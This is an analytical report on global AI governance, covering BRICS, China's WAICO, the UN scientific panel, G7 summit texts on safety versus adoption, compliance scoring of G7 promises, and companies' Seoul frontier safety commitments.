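At their summit in Rio, the BRICS leaders adopted a separate statement on the global governance of AI. They called on the UN to lead the development of global rules and described AI as an opportunity for inclusive growth, but warned that it could widen the gap between rich and poor countries. AI seems to have been easier to agree on than most subjects. The group's foreign ministers had failed to agree on a joint communiqué in April, and neither Xi Jinping nor Vladimir Putin travelled to the summit, although Putin took part by video.

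The BRICS statement gives countries such as Ethiopia a say in its wording, which they would not have as G7 guests. It gives them little else, because BRICS has no permanent staff to test models or check what members do. The members also asked the UN to lead, acknowledging that rules written by ten countries would not apply to the American companies that build many of the systems their citizens use.

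India took over the BRICS chair for 2026, but its most prominent work on AI that year was the New Delhi summit in February, whose declaration both the United States and China endorsed. India has good reason to prefer such a setting, since it wants American chips and investment and is a rival of China within BRICS.

Fourteen months after Rio, ministers from several BRICS countries accepted the Carolina Principles, an American text that does not mention the UN. Its approach differs from that of the Rio text, but the two don't strictly contradict each other, because the Carolina Principles allow for "international discussions". Governments can support both only because neither requires them to act.

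### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has gone further than any other government in building a new institution. Xi Jinping proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and its general principles included an equal right for developing countries to develop and use AI. In July 2025 the Chinese government proposed an organisation to promote cooperation on AI, with headquarters in Shanghai.

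A year later, on 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Besides China, the founders include Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia. Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026) counts ten African and twelve Asian countries among the founders. By comparison, the Hiroshima Friends Group has six African members after more than two years.

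Eight more countries joined shortly afterwards, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, which would bring the total to 37. The eight probably include Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that their representatives signed on 31 July. None of the countries named in these accounts belongs to the G7.

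The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Its founding treaty gives it a firmer legal basis than the G7, the G20 or BRICS, which have no such treaty. However, a treaty of this kind usually takes effect only after enough signatories have ratified it, and Xinhua's reports give no date for this. According to SESEC, WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance.

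It is also hard to tell from a treaty what an organisation will do. WAICO's stated aim is to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", which any government could support. It could become a place where developing countries write standards together, a channel for Chinese technology and training, or some of both. Much of this will depend on the rules on voting and budgets. If China provides most of the money and staff, an equal vote may give the other members less influence than they expected.

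Tsinghua CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026) reports that China will provide 5,000 specialised AI training places for developing countries. For a ministry with few specialists, these could be more useful than a seat at a leaders' lunch. The training may also lead officials to prefer the Chinese systems they trained on.

In Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), Xi presents WAICO as an answer to "the call of the Global South". UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, called the organisation a "natural development" of Xi's earlier initiative, and said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI. Xinhua is a state agency and had good reason to quote his most favourable remarks, but Guterres's presence in Shanghai was itself valuable to China. The conference that opened the next day drew official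 representatives from 102 countries and international organisations, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026).

### The UN's scientific panel and global dialogue

The UN is the only one of these forums in which every state has a seat. Its General Assembly adopted two general resolutions on AI in 2024, one proposed by the United States and one by China, and each country supported the other's. That September, governments agreed in the Global Digital Compact to create a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI governance. These steps were modest, in keeping with the lack of support for a larger institution.

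The General Assembly settled the details in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity and do not represent their governments. Members are chosen in three steps:

1. The UN invites applications from experts anywhere in the world.
2. The Secretary-General recommends forty of them, with attention to expertise and to a balance of regions and of men and women. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer.
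3. The General Assembly appoints them.

This procedure gives countries outside the G7 a vote on who assesses the evidence, which they can't get as guests. The limit on nationality also prevents American and Chinese scientists from dominating the panel, although most of the leading developers are in those two countries. The panel reviews existing research on AI's capabilities and risks and reports every year. It does not recommend particular policies or cover military uses.

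The United States objected to the panel. In September 2025 Kratsios told a UN meeting that his government rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the panel's forty members by 117 votes to 2. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against, and most American allies voted in favour. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. This is a strong description of a body that only summarises research, but the US government may have worried that governments would later use the panel's reports to justify international rules.

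Americans serve on the panel despite the vote, because members do not need their government's support. Yoshua Bengio, who leads the International AI Safety Report, is also a member. The UN panel's report will overlap with that one but has a different audience. Governments that never joined the Bletchley process helped to commission the UN report and can ask questions about it.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting for all UN members, with companies, researchers and civil society also taking part. Geneva hosted the first session in July 2026, and New York is to host the second in 2027. The General Assembly asked the two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, to summarise the discussion, so the session had no mandate to negotiate binding rules or a declaration. The co-chairs are also meant to look for priorities that governments share,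 which would feed into a later review of the Global Digital Compact.

A chairs' summary lets small states put a concern on record without large states' consent. The panel's scientific work may prove more influential. By the start of September 2026, a UN panel, presumably this one, had warned that AI was developing faster than scientific understanding and government policy. Reuters cited the warning in its report from Chapel Hill, where ministers were discussing how to avoid unnecessary regulation.

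### How the forums compare

| Forum | Members | Speed | Technical capacity | Home states of leading developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Nine months from the start of the American presidency to the Carolina Principles | Borrows from the OECD and the Financial Stability Board | United States and China |
| BRICS | Ten countries at the Rio summit | One statement within Brazil's year as chair | No permanent staff | China only |
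| WAICO | 29 founders, and eight more soon afterwards | One year from proposal to signature | Still being set up | China only |
| United Nations | 193 countries | 22 months from the Global Digital Compact to the first dialogue | A panel of forty scientists | United States and China, but the United States opposed the panel |

The UN is the broadest forum and took the longest, while the G7 produced the Hiroshima code in only five months. But speed depends on the task as well as the number of members, since appointing forty experts from around the world takes longer than approving principles that no government has to follow.

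In principle, the G20 has the most useful combination of features. It is far smaller than the UN, it includes both the United States and China, and a developing country can host it. In 2026, however, it produced a text that avoided the hardest subjects. An agreement is more valuable with both powers present, but either can keep a subject out of it.

BRICS and WAICO avoid an American objection by meeting without the United States. Their members can then agree on development, access and training, which many governments need. They are less likely to influence how an American company tests its next model. But both include China, whose developers release some of the most capable models that anyone can download. If WAICO agreed on safety practices for those models, the practices could affect users everywhere, including in the G7.

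Chesterman argues that the design of institutions can't be separated from the distribution of power, and that a few private companies make many of the most important decisions about frontier AI. On this view, a seat in a forum is worth only as much as the forum's influence over those companies or over the states that can regulate them. None of the four has much influence yet. He also notes that large changes in world institutions have usually followed a crisis, as the UN followed the Second World War, though governments did act early to protect the ozone layer. A scientific panel that every region accepts could be valuable if an AI crisis came, because governments would already have a common source of evidence.

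### Governments that use several forums at once

No forum offers everything, so many governments join any that will admit them. Kazakhstan is a founding member of WAICO, and its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised China's leadership at the Shanghai conference. By August 2026 it had also joined Japan's Hiroshima Friends Group, and it has been invited to the G20 in Miami. The Global Summitry Project thinks the United States invited it mainly for its critical materials and energy routes. Kazakhstan can thus take up Chinese training, attend workshops in Tokyo and speak to the American president without having to choose among them.

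Indonesia has more formal power. It belongs to the G20 and BRICS, signed the WAICO agreement and joined the Friends Group in 2025. It therefore supports a code for developers that includes testing models before release, a BRICS call for the UN to lead, and a G20 warning against unnecessary regulation. Companies in Jakarta can't tell from these which rules to expect. Indonesia is sensible to keep its options open while the United States and China compete for its support.

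Brazil has been more consistent. It used its G20 presidency in 2024 and its BRICS chairmanship in 2025 to give the UN a role in AI governance. It attended the Evian summit as a partner in 2026 but has stayed out of the Friends Group. Few governments could copy this strategy, because it takes experienced diplomats and the chance to host two major groups in a row. A country with a small ministry and two or three AI specialists would struggle even to read all the drafts, so the UN's single annual report and meeting may be its most realistic way to take part.

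## How do summit texts weigh safety against rapid deployment?

Throughout 2024, G7 governments described the AI they wanted as "safe, secure and trustworthy". From the Kananaskis summit in June 2025, they described it as "secure, responsible and trustworthy", and the Paris ministers' declaration of May 2026 uses "safe" and "safety" only in passages about children. The G7's promises changed less clearly than its wording. The ministers in Paris named more severe dangers than the leaders at Kananaskis had, but they mostly offered help with adoption.

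### Four sets of promises

| | Italian presidency, 2024 | Kananaskis, June 2025 | Montreal, December 2025 | Paris, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing and safeguards | Standards for testing AI used at work, human oversight, possible penalties | A toolkit for companies that use AI, and publicity for the Hiroshima reports | The toolkit, and a request to make the Hiroshima reports easier to understand | Talks on comparing risk assessments and on detecting AI-generated content |
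| Adoption | A report on what holds small firms back | A public-sector challenge and a roadmap for small firms | A blueprint for small firms | A readiness test for small firms, and shared terms for "open" AI |
| Energy | Not in the leaders' section on AI | A work plan by the end of the year | Left to energy ministers, who had agreed the plan in October | Voluntary sharing of good practice |
| Computing | Access for developing countries | Access for small firms | More public and private investment | Support through the AI Hub in Africa |
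| Skills | Retraining, including for displaced workers | Exchanges of AI talent | Training inside companies, and placements for students | An online training hub |

The firmest safeguards date from Italy's G7 presidency and concern ordinary workplaces. In March 2024, the technology ministers of the G7 (2024) committed to an "appropriate balance" between innovation and guardrails. At Apulia in June, the G7 leaders asked their labour ministers for a plan on AI at work. The labour ministers agreed on one in Cagliari that September, in the G7's *Towards an Inclusive Human-Centered Approach for New Challenges* (2024). The plan includes technical standards for testing systems that affect workers' rights, such as recruitment software. Employers would tell workers when they use AI and remain responsible for decisions about staff, even those an AI system made. The plan also mentions audits and penalties.

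The measures in the G7 labour ministers' AI plan are all "actions to consider", so a government could support the plan and change nothing. *Labour Ministers agree G7 AI plan, but ignore cost-of-living and climate crises*, from the Trade Union Advisory Committee to the OECD (TUAC), welcomed the commitment to consult workers. At Kananaskis, G7 leaders followed up with an even softer measure, a voluntary collection of good practice, which appeared as the Government of Canada's *Compendium of best practices for a human-centered development and use*. The compendium can help willing employers, but it gives labour inspectors no new powers.

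The Kananaskis statement, "AI for Prosperity", is mainly about getting more organisations to use AI. The G7 leaders planned "Rapid Solution Labs" for problems in government and a shared catalogue of open-source tools. Their roadmap for small firms covers computing, business advice, examples of successful use and exchanges of skilled staff. They promised nothing on testing models before release. A toolkit for companies that use AI comes under a heading about trust, but the leaders valued even trust partly because it "unlocks market opportunities".

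Canada also hosted the G7's first summit with commitments on AI, at Charlevoix in 2018, which makes that summit's statement a natural comparison for the 2025 one. Kirton counts 21 of 24 AI commitments in 2018 as dealing with risks, but only eight of 47 in 2025. The share did fall, but the 2018 figure seems too high. Five of the 24 commitments promise to involve women, under-represented groups and marginalised people in AI, to promote its use by companies, and to encourage investment. None of the five mentions a risk, yet Kirton excludes only three of the 24.

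G7 ministers delivered much of the AI Adoption Roadmap in Montreal. The *Statement on the SME AI Adoption Blueprint* (2025) recommends faster broadband, cheaper computing, better datasets, training and finance for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs). On rules, the ministers wanted a "pro-innovation environment" and clear guidance, and warned that companies with unresolved legal worries may avoid AI or use it badly. Some governments have funded the roadmap. Canada is spending 174 million Canadian dollars over three years on adoption programmes, and its 2025 budget included 925.6 million for computing capacity, according to *Implementing the G7 AI Adoption Roadmap* from its industry department, ISED.

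The Paris declaration covered severe risks again. In it, the G7 ministers (2026) recognised that malicious people might use AI for cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities, none of which the Kananaskis leaders had mentioned. In response, the ministers planned discussions with the OECD and the international network of testing institutes on making risk assessments easier to compare. By October, they were also discussing loss of control and measures before release, according to the chair's statement from their online meeting.

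France also wanted the Paris text to address the environmental impact of computing. France and the United States disagreed on this, according to Dawn's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026). The ministers acknowledged that AI will put growing pressure on electricity grids, and France's digital minister, Anne Le Henanff, presented American acceptance of the subject as progress. The concession was small, since the United States had agreed to almost the same sentence at Kananaskis a year earlier.

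### Counting sentences in the Paris declaration

Two sections of the Paris declaration are about AI itself, and their headings suggest an even split: "Promoting Secure AI" and "Boosting AI Adoption for Economic Growth". Together they contain 35 sentences, which can be sorted by these rules:

- A sentence counts as safety if it names a risk or harm from AI, or a way to find, report or reduce one. This includes the Hiroshima process and calls for AI to be "secure".
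- It counts as deployment if it concerns wider use of AI, the benefits of that use, or something that makes it easier, such as skills or open models.
- It counts as both if it meets both tests.
- The words "trust" and "trustworthy" alone do not count as safety, because a product can win trust through good marketing.
- A sentence that only introduces, explains or gives thanks for something takes the category of that thing.

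| Section | Safety only | Deployment only | Both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promoting Secure AI | 8 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Boosting AI Adoption for Economic Growth | 0 | 18 | 1 | 19 |
| Total | 8 | 22 | 5 | 35 |

Half of the section on security is about deployment, counting sentences that cover both deployment and safety. The section on adoption mentions safety only once.

Three sentences are hard to classify. The one in which ministers welcome the Friends Group and its action plan counts as safety because the group supports the Hiroshima code, but half of the plan is about using AI. A sentence on buying AI for government counts as deployment, although it also mentions transparency and accountability. Another promotes open AI "while ensuring trust in technologies", which might refer to safeguards. Moving all three to the mixed column gives seven sentences on safety, 20 on deployment and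 eight on both. Limiting the definition of safety to dangerous models and severe misuse would also remove three sentences on detecting AI-generated content.

The choice of sections affects the safety count more than any of these cases does. The declaration has another long section on protecting minors, and including it would raise the count considerably, though most of it concerns online services in general.

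The mixed sentences best show how ministers see the relationship between safety and deployment. Four of the five present work on risk as supporting innovation or adoption. None of the 35 sentences mentions a case where safety and deployment conflict, such as a useful model that fails a test, or describes what a government should do then. The ministers seem to have avoided weighing the two by treating safety as a means to deployment.

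### Does safety bring adoption?

The British government argues most openly that safety encourages people to adopt AI. In the UK government's *G7 nations agree first-ever joint approach to protecting children online*, issued after the Paris meeting, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that people and businesses would see the benefits of AI only when they trusted that its development was safe and responsible. Britain's AI minister writes in a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) that an up-to-date, shared understanding of what AI can do will "build trust, enable adoption". Organised business agrees in general terms, with Business at OECD's *Business Perspectives on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calling for trust "at the centre" of the technology's development.

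If this is right, companies that hold back from AI should give distrust as a reason. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, collected companies' reasons in 2025. The figures below for medium-sized and large firms come from *Why European businesses are not using AI tools* (Markeviciute, 2026). Those for firms that had considered AI come from *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, published by BCCI, a Bulgarian chamber of commerce, which did not give figures for cost or ethics.

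| Reason for not using AI | Firms with 50–249 employees | Firms with 250 or more | Firms with 10 or more that had considered AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of expertise | 10.5% | 10.3% | 70.3% |
| Privacy and data protection | 8.0% | 9.3% | 52.7% |
| Unclear legal consequences | 7.5% | 8.1% | 53.6% |
| Cost | 5.7% | 5.5% | – |
| Ethical concerns | 3.5% | 3.4% | – |
| AI is not useful | 2.1% | 1.6% | 17.8% |

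The percentages in the last column are much higher because they exclude firms that never considered using AI. The smaller figures probably include every firm of that size, even those that already use it. In both sets of figures, the main obstacle is a lack of people who know how to use AI, which model testing would not fix.

Worries about privacy support the British argument, since a company that fears leaking its customers' data needs safeguards it can rely on. Ipsos' *Making AI Work for the D9+* (2026), on a group of digitally advanced EU countries, also reports a gap in trust over whether AI tools are accurate and reliable. But these are everyday concerns, and the survey answers don't show that firms are waiting for better tests of whether a frontier model could help make a weapon.

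Many small firms have adopted AI without much care. OECD's *Generative AI and the SME workforce* finds that attitudes to the technology do not appear to be a major barrier for them. A third or fewer of those using generative AI were training staff, setting internal guidelines or looking into the legal issues. A later OECD survey covered more than 2,000 small and medium-sized firms in twelve countries. EntNerd's *OECD Study* reports that 61 percent used at least one AI application and that 76 percent of those users were "novices" with simple tools for isolated tasks. OECD's *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (2026) says the sample wasn't representative. It names lack of time, maintenance costs and missing skills as the obstacles to using digital tools well.

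Trust may matter more for moving beyond trial use. A business owner can try a chatbot for advertising copy without trusting it much, but would need more assurance before letting it handle payments. The labour ministers in Cagliari cited OECD surveys in which workers fared better with AI at firms that had consulted them. This correlation may not be causal, since firms that consult their staff may be better run in other ways.

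Public bodies have different reasons for caution because they must be able to explain decisions about a citizen's benefits or taxes. The Kananaskis leaders referred to "barriers" in the public sector without listing them, so readers can't tell from their statement whether more safety testing would remove any. A serious accident could make trust far more important than it is now, which surveys of present obstacles can't measure.

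### What do rules cost?

The Trump administration is the leading advocate of the view that early regulation reduces growth and weakens technological leadership. It made this case at the Paris summit in 2025 and to the G20 in 2026. European officials have accepted part of this argument. Markeviciute reports that EU policymakers are trying to simplify the rules on AI and data protection to reduce paperwork and overlap.

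Direct estimates of the cost of regulation are old and incomplete. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it expected compliance to cost about 6,000 to 7,000 euros for a typical high-risk system worth 170,000 euros, and verification to cost another 3,000 to 7,500 euros. Together, these would add 5 to 9 percent to the price. The estimate came before legislators added duties for general-purpose models, so it is a poor guide to what a frontier developer pays. For a large developer, the main burden may be delay, which is harder to measure in money.

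Uncertainty also burdens firms. More than half of the EU firms that had considered AI cited "unclear legal consequences", but that answer doesn't show whether they want fewer rules or clearer ones. Repeated changes to a law can also make it less clear. The Montreal ministers suggested that making rules more compatible across borders would reduce the burden on small firms, which doesn't require weaker protection.

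Differences within Europe suggest that regulation isn't the main influence on AI adoption. Eurostat's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026) reports that 42 percent of Danish businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, compared with 16.4 percent in Italy, although both countries have the same AI Act and privacy law. Use across the EU rose from 8.1 to 20 percent over two years in which the Act became law. Most of its duties did not yet apply, so these figures don't measure the effect of full enforcement, but the prospect of the law evidently didn't stop companies from adopting AI.

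Comparisons with the United States are rougher because national surveys count different firms and define AI use differently. ISED's *The SME AI adoption blueprint* lists adoption rates of 9.25 percent for the United States and 20.5 percent for the United Kingdom in 2025, and 19.75 percent for Germany in 2024. The American figure may therefore understate the true rate, but it does not support the idea that light regulation speeds up adoption. The blueprint lists regulatory uncertainty as one of six groups of challenges for small firms, alongside broadband, data and computing, company culture, skills and finance.

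The argument is stronger for developers than for users. A rule that delays one company's model for three months could let a foreign rival take its customers, and an American official would reasonably worry about China. But the United States already led in frontier models before the AI Act existed, so European regulation can't explain how it gained that lead. If every large developer had to pass the same test, none would be at a disadvantage, though only if China's developers faced something similar.

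### Is deployment outrunning safety?

Some analysts think neither argument addresses the main problem, which is that companies release models faster than anyone learns to control them. Shamir and Khullar (2025), two analysts at the research institute RAND Europe, come close to this view in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*. They criticised the Kananaskis leaders for largely neglecting frontier models. They cited a finding by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI, that the length of task an AI agent could handle was doubling about every seven months, and pointed to Anthropic's decision to put Claude Opus 4 in a stricter safety class.

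Shamir and Khullar wanted G7 countries to research dangerous capabilities together, coordinate what companies disclose and share intelligence about attacks that use AI, but they did not ask for a halt. They argued that this cooperation would make adoption among allies more secure, so they partly agree with the British government. Unlike the government, they think models are changing so quickly that the work has to happen now.

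Events in 2026 strengthened the case for safety, especially on cybersecurity. Kirton (2026) writes in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* that Anthropic's Mythos model shocked all the G7 leaders because it exposed weaknesses in the systems that protect their governments, armed forces and companies. He thinks this shock and the American access order a few days before the Evian summit forced them to reconsider their interests in regulation. The leaders were therefore reacting to an existing model, instead of deciding beforehand what evidence they would want to see.

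Developers' own statements that year support the same conclusion. Anthropic complained that the American government's standard would halt new releases. The complaint was self-interested, but it implies that no leading developer could promise safeguards that nobody can get around. In the October Hiroshima reports, most organisations that build or use AI agents described no check on the tools and data an agent can reach.

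Evaluators' methods have improved, but governments still lack the risk thresholds they planned in Seoul. As a result, officials may learn more about a danger but still have no agreed response to it.

This evidence shows a gap between what companies release and what they can guarantee. It doesn't show that the gap is growing or that developers can't close it, because that would take several years of comparable test results, which the companies' reports rarely contain. The evidence also concerns release, whereas most of the G7's promises on deployment concern adoption. Adoption can increase without faster releases of frontier models, since a bakery, for example, can learn to use an existing tool for its accounts.

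A government could carry out nearly all of the Montreal blueprint and also require stricter tests before release. Safety and rapid deployment conflict in a few cases, such as powerful models that help both security teams and attackers, and open models that developers can't withdraw once people have downloaded them. The G7 texts would be more useful if they dealt with those cases. At Evian, the leaders discussed safe and rapid deployment over lunch, but they asked in writing only for further discussion of opportunities and risks.

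### What speed means for poorer countries

A clinic in rural Malawi needs electricity, a connection, staff who know the tool and a model that works in its patients' language before it can benefit from AI, so a faster release in California may not help it sooner. Similar gaps are already growing between firms in rich countries. *SME AI adoption gap widens* (2026), from the international small business association ICSB, reports that the share of small firms using AI across the OECD rose from 7 to 17.5 percent between 2023 and 2025, but that they fell 11 percentage points further behind larger firms. The countries with the least computing power and the fewest specialists are likely to fall behind in the same way.

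The obstacles that slow a country's adoption of AI don't protect it from the risks. A criminal abroad can use an AI model to find flaws in a Kenyan bank's software or to imitate a customer's voice, even if hardly anyone in Kenya uses that model. The bank probably has fewer security staff than a large American one, and its government has no authority over the developer. For such a country, a delay for testing in the United States may do little damage, because local adoption would have taken longer anyway, while the tests could prevent harm. This holds only if the testers consider conditions outside rich countries, including local languages.

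A serious argument for rapid deployment is that AI could help more where doctors and teachers are scarce, so each year of delay may do more harm there than in France. The Paris ministers mentioned an International Agency for Research on Cancer project that uses AI to detect disease, especially in low- and middle-income countries. Strict rules could also most affect open models, which a local company can adapt and run without a foreign supplier's permission. That independence looks more valuable after the American order of June 2026, but anyone who downloads such a model may also be able to remove its safeguards.

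The G7 has acknowledged developing countries' AI needs more often than it has funded them. In 2024 its technology ministers stressed building local AI capacity that reflects local cultures and languages, and its labour ministers called for decent conditions for the people who label training data, many of them in developing countries. At Kananaskis the leaders acknowledged developing countries' fears of "disruption and exclusion". Yet by June 2026 the AI Hub had counted only about $3 million in "compute cells" for Africa, while Canada's 2025 budget alone set aside roughly 200 times as much for computing. A national supercomputer and a programme for start-ups are different things, but the gap suggests that G7 governments are mainly speeding up adoption in their own countries.

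## Do governments and companies keep their summit promises?

G7 governments score well on their AI promises, averaging about 91 percent on the G7 Research Group's scale for seven promises that leaders made between 2018 and 2025. Companies did worse on the promises they made in Seoul in 2024. By November 2025, eight of the twenty signatories had not published the safety framework they had promised for February 2025. These results alone are weak evidence about safety, because most of the government promises were easy to keep and most of the company frameworks were vague.

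### How the scores work

Volunteers, some of them students, have reported on G7 summits every year since 1996. They follow the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026). They first split the leaders' texts into commitments, which are public, collective promises of future action precise enough to measure. The verbs "pledge", "agree" and "continue to" signal a commitment, but "welcome" and "urge" do not. A sentence can contain several commitments if it names several separate actions.

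The analysts can't check everything, so they choose about twenty commitments that together reflect the summit. They may also favour those that governments can carry out within a year and those with enough public information. They then give each member one of three scores:

- +1 for full or nearly full compliance
- 0 for work in progress, or when something outside the government's control got in the way
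- −1 for failure, for action against the promise, or when the analysts find no evidence at all

To turn an average into a percentage, they add 1, divide by 2 and multiply by 100. A group of governments that had all started work and finished nothing would average 0, which converts to 50 percent.

### One promise about AI at work

At Apulia in 2024, G7 leaders promised to work towards AI that supports inclusion and equal opportunities at work. *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025) gave +1 to members that took at least four "strong actions", such as retraining programmes or funding for research on jobs. Members got 0 for one to three strong actions, or for several weak ones, such as attending meetings. France got 0 and the other seven members, counting the EU, got +1. The average was +0.88, which converts to 94 percent.

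The evidence for the American score shows how generous the method can be. It includes a fellowship programme for AI experts, an ambassador's meetings in Paraguay, a subsidy for a South Korean company's chip factory in Indiana, and the launch of the international network of AI safety institutes. These have little to do with equal opportunities at work, and the summit can't have caused the fellowship programme, which the government launched on 17 June 2024, two days after the summit ended.

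In January 2025 the Trump administration repealed President Biden's executive order on safe AI. A member can score −1 for cancelling a strong action, but the analyst decided that the repeal did not directly undermine equal opportunities and kept the score at +1, partly because Trump signed an order on AI education in April. The decision is defensible if the promise covers only inclusion, but the same analyst had counted safety measures, such as agreements to test two developers' models, as evidence of compliance. The analyst therefore gave the government credit for safety measures but hardly penalised it for repealing the safety order.

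### The latest results

The *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) scores compliance with 20 of the summit's 148 commitments from 18 June 2025 to 1 June 2026. Six of the 20 were digital, and two of those were about AI itself. One was to sustain programmes that help small firms adopt AI, and the other was to use AI in energy systems. The table also includes the Apulia promise on work for comparison. The digital percentages are averages of the six published scores.

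| Member | AI at work, 2024 | AI for small firms, 2025 | AI in energy, 2025 | Six digital commitments, 2025 | All twenty, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | +1 | +1 | +1 | 100% | 93% |
| European Union | +1 | +1 | +1 | 100% | 95% |
| France | 0 | +1 | +1 | 92% | 73% |
| Germany | +1 | +1 | +1 | 92% | 78% |
| Italy | +1 | +1 | +1 | 92% | 78% |
| United Kingdom | +1 | +1 | 0 | 92% | 90% |
| United States | +1 | 0 | +1 | 83% | 73% |
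| Japan | +1 | 0 | 0 | 75% | 65% |
| Average | 94% | 88% | 88% | 91% | 80% |

Japan has done more than any other G7 member to keep the Hiroshima process going, but it ranks last on the six digital commitments. These facts are compatible because three of the commitments concern quantum technology and none concerns the Hiroshima code.

Kirton averaged the four AI assessments available to him in December 2025 and got 92 percent, compared with 78 percent for all subjects since the G7 began. He concluded that governments do at home what their leaders promise together. But recent summits have scored well above 78 percent on almost every subject, so it is fairer to compare AI promises with other promises from the same summit.

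| Summit | AI commitments assessed | AI score | All assessed commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlevoix 2018 | 1 | 75% | – |
| Biarritz 2019 | 1 | 100% | – |
| Cornwall 2021 | 1 | 94% | 90% |
| Hiroshima 2023 | 1 | 100% | 96% |
| Apulia 2024 | 1 | 94% | 92% |
| Kananaskis 2025 | 2 | 88% | 80% |

The lead for AI commitments shrinks to between two and eight points. When analysts assess only one commitment, changing one member's score from 0 to +1 raises the overall score by six points, so the leads at Cornwall, Hiroshima and Apulia could each depend on how analysts scored one country.

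Compliance with digital promises as a whole has been slightly below average. Scott puts it at 74 percent across 22 assessed commitments, with the United Kingdom highest at 90 percent and Italy lowest at 51 percent. Her figures don't fit together well, because she puts the worst summit at 72 percent and several others above 90, which should produce an average higher than 74.

### Easy promises and actions already under way

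Two Kananaskis commitments show how much the wording matters. The leaders promised to "continue to work" with developing countries on quality infrastructure, and every member scored +1. They also promised a roadmap for critical minerals markets, with minimum criteria, and the average score was 31 percent. The first promise was easier to meet because a government can nearly always show that it continued to work on something, while the second required a roadmap that contained the criteria.

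Several of the AI promises were easy to keep. At Biarritz the leaders said they would "continue to explore ways to advance our work on AI", and scored 100 percent for compliance. At Kananaskis they promised to "sustain" investment in programmes for small firms, which a government could do by not cutting them. One remedy is to grade ambition separately, as Juricevic (2000) did in *Compliance with G8 Commitments*, partly by whether a promise changed the status quo or only maintained it. Multiplying the ambition and compliance grades would give a less flattering figure, but the headline percentages don't include ambition.

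The method also counts actions that governments would have taken anyway. The Global Governance Program asks for new or altered effort after the summit, but does not require strict proof that the summit caused it. Governments also count such actions themselves. ISED, Canada's industry department, lists Japan's AI Act among members' actions under the Kananaskis roadmap, although Japan's parliament passed it in May 2025, a month before the leaders met. In *G7 France: The Évian Summit*, Marconi credits members with substantial progress after Kananaskis and cites the EU's plan to mobilise 200 billion euros for AI, which the European Commission had announced in February 2025.

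The scores measure effort and are only weak evidence of results. For example, all eight members got full marks on their Apulia commitment to a two-state solution for Israel and Palestine. The three AI promises that the analysts chose to assess from 2024 and 2025 concern work, small firms and energy. None dealt with the hardest subject by requiring a government to test a model or restrict a release.

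The scores are more useful for spotting change, because the analysts publish their evidence, invite corrections and apply similar rules each year. The United States scored 95 percent on the Apulia commitments in December 2024. Rudolph and MacKellar found that by May 2025, four months after President Trump took office, its score had fallen to 75 percent, while every other member's had risen or stayed the same. Lenient marking can't easily explain a fall that large.

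### What companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu.ai from China. Four more joined later, including the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai.

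Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the Paris summit in February 2025. In the text that the UK government published, companies undertook to:

- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it, explain how they chose them and give specific examples
- describe how they would keep risks below those thresholds
- set out what they would do if a model reached one, which in the extreme means not developing or deploying it at all
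- assign responsibility for all this inside the company, and explain what part outsiders play

Under the text, it should also be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, which is a stricter test than anything in the Hiroshima code. Companies may withhold details that are dangerous or commercially sensitive, but they should share more with trusted bodies such as their home governments. They may also change their frameworks if they publicly explain why.

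### Who published, and what

Twelve of the twenty signatory companies had published a framework by November 2025, nine months after the deadline. None of the three Chinese signatories had, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that Samsung had published one only for AI that runs on its devices. No regulator could penalise a signatory for failing to publish. Most of the companies with the best-known models did publish, so failure was more common among companies that probably faced less outside pressure.

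The twelve safety frameworks that companies published scored poorly on risk management. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded them on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion.

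| Area | Median company | A company that copied the best of its peers |
|---|---|---|
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance, such as audits and clear responsibilities | 20% | 75% |
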